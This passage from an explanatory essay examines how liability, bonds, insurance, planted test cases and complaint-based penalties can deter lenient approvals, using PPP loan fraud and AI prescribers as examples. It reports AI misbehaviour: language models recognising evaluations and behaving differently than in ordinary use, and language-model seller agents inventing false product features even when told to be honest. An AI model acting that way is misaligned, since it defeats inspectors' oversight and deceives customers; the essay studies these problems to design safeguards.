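Assigning customers to providers would weaken the reward for good service, and that loss can be serious. English hospitals seem to have improved after 2006, when patients could choose between them at fixed prices, and random assignment would have removed the pressure to attract patients. Assignment therefore makes more sense for services such as vehicle inspections, where many customers mainly want approval and other people bear much of the harm from a lax check. Patients who want a careful provider should probably keep their choice, with minimum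 checks required of every provider to protect patients from cuts they cannot see. It is less clear whether to assign providers for drugs such as GLP-1s, which attract both kinds of customer.

Finally, established firms may try to shape the rules to keep out new competitors. The National Pharmacy Association, which represents independent pharmacies, welcomed the British rules and said the regulator had listened to its concerns (National Pharmacy Association's *Pharmacies back new GPhC online weight loss jab rules* (2025)). Its members have an advantage over online sellers because they can weigh a customer in the shop. But Pharmacy Business' *GPhC introduces additional safeguards for online supply of weight loss medicines* reports that the CCA, which represents large pharmacy companies, considered the existing rules sufficient if pharmacies followed them.

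Firms can more easily capture a rule that prescribes a method only some of them can afford. Britain requires reliable evidence of the customer's weight but accepts several ways of getting it, so a new seller can compete by finding a cheaper or faster one. A rule that every customer must visit a shop would have shut out online sellers altogether.

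## Market designs that make a wrong approval costly

Shared records and assigned customers reduce what a provider earns from a wrong approval. A regulator can also raise d × F, the other side of the leniency condition, by catching more wrong approvals or making each one more expensive for the provider.

Liability can make a wrong approval costly without an inspector. Birch, the invented company that sends few renewals to a physician for review, saves $1.50 per customer a month and causes one extra serious bleed for every 1,000 customers. If each bleed led to $100,000 in damages, Birch would pay an average of $100 per customer, and it would bring the reviews back even if customers didn't know they existed.

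A liability rule also did well in the credence-goods experiments, with both students and AI agents, but its enforcement there was perfect, unlike enforcement by courts.

### Why harmed customers rarely collect

Birch would still gain from cutting reviews if it had to pay for fewer than 1.5% of the extra bleeds. A share that low is plausible. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from New York in 1984, found that only 8 of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a malpractice claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the share was about 1.5%, and not every claim succeeds.

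If a patient does sue, American courts usually require her to show that Birch's negligence was more likely than not the cause of her bleed. Blood thinners cause some bleeding however careful the provider is. Birch's customers bleed twice as often as those of its careful rival, Alder, so about half of Birch's bleeds would have happened anyway. These averages alone fall just short of the legal standard, so Birch could double the number of bleeds without paying anyone. A patient might still win if her own record showed that she had reported a new painkiller and the software had failed to account for it.

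Liability is weakest when the customer wanted the wrong approval. A driver who shopped for a false pass on his car's inspection will not sue the garage that gave it to him. A pedestrian he injures could sue, but would first have to discover that the pass was false.

### Lenders that kept the fee and passed on the loss

The US Paycheck Protection Program shows what can happen when approvers bear almost none of the harm from a wrong approval. Launched in April 2020, it offered small businesses loans they did not have to repay if they spent the money on wages and certain other costs. Private lenders approved the applications, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed each loan in full if the lender had followed the program's rules.

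Lenders earned a fee only when they approved an application. At the 2020 rate of 5% for small loans, refusing a $20,000 application cost a lender $1,000. A new fee scale raised that to $2,500 in 2021.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched loan records for signs of false applications. They flagged unregistered businesses, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job counts that did not match what the owner had told another relief program. In *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), Griffin told Congress that 1.41 million of 11.5 million loans were flagged, and that the flagged loans were worth $64.2 billion. He also described 938 loans of exactly $20,000 to supposed crop farms in downtown Chicago.

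Fintechs, which lend mainly online, had by far the worst record. Griffin said their loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent as other lenders' loans, and that the 12 lenders with the most misreporting were all fintechs. The pattern held after he and his colleagues adjusted for differences between loans and borrowers. According to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, from the McCombs School of Business, 23% of fintech loans had at least one flag, compared with 12% of all loans.

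A flag does not prove fraud, and a lender's flag rate also depends on who applies to it. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that police had recorded gang members recommending Womply and Blueacorn to each other. The two firms handled nearly a third of the loans funded in 2021. Their customers were shopping for approval, as drivers with failing cars do, so even a small difference in caution could have produced a large difference in fraud.

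The choice of customers is a weaker explanation for the committee's evidence from inside the firms. Blueacorn received over $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million on preventing fraud. Its reviewers were told to spend less than 30 seconds on each application. At Kabbage, another fintech, a manager told the fraud specialists she or he supervised that "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk."

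The lenders had a serious defense. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames Congress and the SBA for removing safeguards to get the money out quickly. The SBA told lenders that a minimal review of borrowers' calculations could be reasonable, and promised to "hold harmless" any lender that relied on borrowers' documents when forgiving loans. Cross River, one of the largest fintech lenders, said its fraud checks far exceeded the SBA's requirements, KTVZ reported. A trade group told KYMA that fintechs had helped save hundreds of thousands of small businesses while many traditional lenders turned away businesses they did not already know.

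The point about access is strong, because some of those refusals were surely wrong. Cato cites evidence that fintechs made a larger share of their loans to Black-owned businesses and that borrowers used them more in areas with few bank branches. But all lenders worked under the same program rules, so the rules cannot explain why their records differed so much. Square and Intuit, both fintechs, had some of the lowest rates of misreporting. They already knew many of their borrowers, which made checking cheaper.

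Urgency cannot explain the whole problem. Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by fintechs was four times as high in 2021 as at the start, when businesses needed the money fastest, even though lenders had had a year to improve their checks. According to Griffin, prosecutors had acted on fewer than one in 10,000 of the flagged loans by mid-2022. If a lender expected the same odds, a penalty would have to exceed $10 million per loan to outweigh a $1,000 fee.

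A lender that shares the loss from fraudulent loans has a reason to check for fraud. If it earns a 5% fee and bears the full loss, a loan is profitable on average only when the chance of fraud is below 5%. If it bears 20% of the loss, the limit rises to 5% / 20% = 25%, and if it bears none, there is no limit. On the SBA's ordinary loans, lenders typically bear 15% to 25% of any loss. A larger share would deter more fraud, but would also lead lenders to refuse more honest borrowers who lack paperwork.

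Pressure from a partner with something at stake can also help. Celtic Bank, a regulated lender, kept checking on the fintech Bluevine and pushed it to add new software and manual reviews. The committee reported that fraud fell steeply afterwards. Other lenders told the committee that they had spot-checked only a small share of their partners' files.

### Providers that cannot pay

Kabbage earned more than $217 million in fees in 2020 and sold most of its assets that October, and what remained of the company later went bankrupt. According to the Justice Department's *Kabbage Inc. Agrees to Resolve Allegations*, the government accepted a claim of up to $120 million against the bankrupt company, to be paid only if enough money was left for creditors of that rank. The company admitted that it had miscalculated loans, but no court ruled on the allegation that it had knowingly neglected fraud checks.

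When a company has no money left to recover, one option is to sue its managers personally. The Justice Department's *United States Joins Lawsuit Against Former Executives of Kabbage Inc* announced a suit against three former executives under a law that allows damages of three times the government's losses. The claims are allegations. SBA OIG (2025) reported that Stephanie Hockridge, one of Blueacorn's founders, had received a ten-year prison sentence and an order to repay over $63 million. But that was for a scheme to obtain fraudulent loans, which is much easier to prosecute than careless approval.

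A *bond* secures the penalty money in advance. In the invented small town, a garage earned $24 from a wrong pass, and a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty gave it an expected cost of $50. An owner with only $10,000 to lose faces an expected cost of $10, so he passes the car. If he must first deposit $50,000 that the state can keep, his expected cost is $50 again and he refuses. Bonds would suit new garages in particular, since many of them soon closed.

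If a garage owner's cost of capital is 10% a year, a $50,000 bond costs him $5,000 a year. New York's facilities averaged about 610 tests a year, which brought in roughly $6,700 at $11 each. The bond would take three-quarters of that revenue and could drive out honest garages with little capital. A bonding company might charge a trustworthy garage much less for a guarantee, and it would have its own reason to turn away a reckless one.

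*Compulsory insurance* pays victims when a provider can't, and it can also turn the risk of a rare lawsuit into a regular premium. Suppose 3% of the patients harmed by Birch's missing reviews collect $100,000 each. An insurer that knew about the missing reviews would charge Birch $3 more per customer than Alder, which is twice what Birch saves by skipping them. An insurer that couldn't tell the two apart would charge both the same. Birch would then keep its saving while Alder's premiums covered part of Birch's claims, so insurance without inspection could make matters worse.

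Insurers also compete, and one that asks for logs and escalation records may lose customers to one that asks for nothing. But unlike a garage, the lax insurer eventually pays for the losses its own mistakes cause.

### How insurers treated AI in 2025 and 2026

For years, many American business insurance policies covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this changed in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability cover. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley had already written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors.

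Insurers have made different choices. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found the market split, with no clear standard. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026).

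For an AI prescriber, professional liability policies matter most, since general liability cover usually excludes mistakes in professional services. But the reasons for insurers' caution apply to both kinds of policy. Lyons notes that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. Insurers normally rely on claims being mostly independent, so that many customers' premiums cover a few customers' losses. A faulty update to a prescriber's software would affect all its patients at once.

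Wrong approvals are also hard to price, because insurers have little experience with them. A lawyer told Carrier Management that most lawsuits over AI so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. A lenient approval may not look like a malfunction, and Claims Journal reports that insurers are still debating who should cover a costly decision by an agent that acted as designed.

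Some specialists have moved in the other direction. Armilla AI (2026) announced policies of up to $25 million per organization, which would cover 250 claims of $100,000. Fortune (2025) described AIUC, a start-up that planned to combine a safety standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agent is. Under that design, Birch would pay more than Alder if the audits detected the missing reviews. It will take several years of claims to show whether the design makes companies more careful.

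If few insurers will cover AI decisions, compulsory insurance effectively bans any provider that cannot find a policy. Letting companies insure themselves, as Utah allows its AI prescribers to do, avoids the ban but brings back the problem of providers that cannot pay.

### Testing with planted cases

A higher chance of detection deters even providers too poor to pay a large fine, because a regulator can take away their license. In 2010, New York audited vehicle testers about once for every 1,000 tests. In Gujarat, repeat measurements covered a fifth of the auditors' readings, and the auditors became far more honest.

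Secret shoppers are useful when the customer wants a wrong approval, since neither side will report it. American states have used them against tobacco sales to minors since the 1990s, sending teenagers to try to buy cigarettes at randomly chosen shops. The share of shops that sold to them fell from about 40% in 1997 to under 10% in 2011, though publicity and changing attitudes to smoking probably contributed. Teenagers who want to smoke can learn which shops will sell to them, so their access may have fallen less.

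Inspectors can test an AI provider on thousands of invented cases in an afternoon, which is faster than sending people to shops or clinics. They could submit the same patient's case twice, changing only her dose or adding a new painkiller, and see whether the decision changed. The software can also log every question, every record searched and the reason for each decision. A doctor who approved 30 requests an hour could not reconstruct each one as completely.

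An inspector needs enough cases to tell a careful provider from a lenient one. If the careful provider approves 1% of unsafe requests and the lenient one approves 3%, they would average one and three wrong approvals in 100 unsafe cases, and chance could easily hide that difference. The table shows how often the inspector would misjudge each provider when failing any provider that reached a set number of wrong approvals.

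| Unsafe test cases | Wrong approvals that fail the test | Careful providers failed by mistake | Lenient providers passed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 8% | 42% |
| 500 | 10 | 3% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 1% | 1% |

About 500 unsafe cases are therefore enough for a fairly reliable verdict. Comparing two providers whose rates are both unknown takes around 770 unsafe cases each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one real request in ten is unsafe, an inspector would need to review about 5,000 ordinary requests to find 500 unsafe ones. Inspectors could therefore learn much more from planted cases than from Doctronic's early results.

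The calculation assumes that each case is a separate test. If the inspector wrote 50 situations and changed the patient's name ten times in each, software that misjudged one situation would probably misjudge all ten versions of it. The 500 cases might then carry little more information than 50.

A provider may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A company could similarly give inspectors a more careful version of its software than it gives patients. The model itself might also distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading language models often could, though less accurately than people.

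Invented patients may also be easier to assess than real ones, who send blurred photographs, forget which medications they take and lie about their weight. Testing the software alone also won't show whether a tired physician approves whatever it escalates.

An inspector can reduce these problems by sending planted cases through the public website, under identities arranged by the state, and by having independent physicians re-examine a random sample of real decisions. If a provider does well on the planted cases but badly on the real ones, either the test is flawed or the provider is being dishonest. Pharmacy records would show whether the provider had left any approvals out of its logs.

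### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace that lists many AI sellers may have no way to check their claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a marketplace could discipline sellers using only customers' complaints. Language-model agents wrote product listings in a simulated market built from real brands' catalogs. They rarely invented features when their product was distinctive, but did so much more often when rivals sold the same thing. Even when the agents were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

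A simple penalty lowers a seller's rating in proportion to its complaints. But some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so this also hurts honest sellers, who kept only 91% of their sales under one such rule. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty of

c × (1 + λ × r) × (D − τ)

whenever the complaint rate, D, is above a tolerated level, τ, and no penalty otherwise. The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. They set τ at about 7.5% and λ at about 3.6. A seller with complaints from 6% of customers loses nothing. At 15%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with the worst, because customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and so miss more of its lies.

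Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, and buyers fared better than under any other penalty tested, partly because the rule sent fewer of them to dishonest sellers. The agents hardly reacted to losing reputation until Yang and colleagues used a note after each loss to ask them to reconsider their recent changes. When the agents had a lasting memory of that note, the rate of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two least honest models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. As with the meme-posting agents, a penalty may work only if the company also changes the agent.

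The rule depends on misled customers complaining more than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues found that it failed when the two groups' complaint rates were similar. This is a serious obstacle in prescribing, where patients seldom notice a skipped check. Where customers want approval, complaints may even count against careful providers, since patients who are refused stimulants are more likely to complain than those who get them. The method for estimating τ also assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If most providers had become lenient, their complaint rate would become the standard.

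Sellers can also escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market with 12 sellers of used cars and 12 buyers, all played by language models. One dishonest operator controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated each purchase. When one of the operator's sellers fell below a rating of 0.3 out of 1, the operator replaced it with a new identity rated 0.8.

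With three false identities among the 12 sellers, the operator took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. That is well below its share of the sellers, so ratings still gave buyers some protection. But honest sellers suffered too, because buyers grew wary and made about six offers a round instead of ten. In a market with six false identities, instructing buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality cut the operator's share of revenue by roughly 30%.

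These buyers learned the car's true quality after every purchase, so reputation works better in this market than it would in prescribing. Done's founder created a second company to get around pharmacies' blocks, so the tactic is not confined to simulations. Starting every new seller with a poor rating would make the tactic less useful, but it would also punish honest newcomers. For regulated services, it would be better to attach the record to the company's owners and the physicians responsible, or to require a bond for each new name, larger than what a fraudulent company could earn before its ratings fell.

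### When penalties make providers too careful

A provider that pays for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals will refuse too often. Suppose a wrong approval does $9,000 of harm and a wrong refusal does $1,000. As calculated at the start, the provider should approve whenever the chance of danger is below 10%. But if it must pay for all the harm from wrong approvals, and a refusal costs it only $40 in lost business, it will approve only when the chance of danger is below about 0.4% ($40 / $9,000). Every patient whose chance of danger is between 0.4% and 10% will be refused or escalated, although approval would be better for her on average.

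Fear of lawsuits seems to affect doctors in this way. In a 2003 survey of 824 Pennsylvania specialists by Studdert and colleagues, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or referring patients to other doctors. 42% said they had restricted their practice, in some cases by avoiding patients with complicated problems. Ordering these tests and referrals resembles needless escalation, and avoiding patients resembles wrong refusal. These figures are self-reported, though, and come from a time when many doctors were angry about the cost of insurance.

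Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% after states limited malpractice liability, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue but their families can. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits lowered inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. But Paik, Black and Hyman (2017) found that limits on damages introduced between 2002 and 2005 did not reduce Medicare's hospital spending. Defensive medicine is probably real, but its extent is uncertain, and these studies measure excess treatment better than they measure refusals.

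Competition can correct some of this excess caution, because rivals can accept patients whom a provider wrongly refused. This does not work if every provider faces the same one-sided penalty.

The more direct remedy is to charge for wrong refusals too. If the provider above also paid $1,000 for each one, it would approve whenever the chance of danger was below 10.4%, very close to the right level. Refused patients rarely sue, so a regulator would have to measure these errors itself. It could include safe patients among the planted cases and have physicians review a random sample of refusals and escalations. The provider would pay less for an unnecessary escalation than for a wrong refusal, in proportion to the delay and expense the escalation caused.

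Counting both errors can change which provider looks better. If 100 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, the strict provider, which approves 1% of the unsafe requests and refuses 20% of the safe ones, makes one wrong approval and 180 wrong refusals. The more lenient provider, which approves 3% of the unsafe requests and refuses 5% of the safe ones, makes three wrong approvals and 45 wrong refusals. With the harms above, the strict provider causes $189,000 of damage and the lenient one $72,000.

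The strict provider does less harm only if a wrong approval is more than 67.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That may well be true of a drug that can kill and has a safe substitute, but it is very unlikely for an acne cream. A regulator would therefore need to set a separate ratio for each group of drugs and publish it before testing, so that companies could not argue for a more favorable one after seeing their results.
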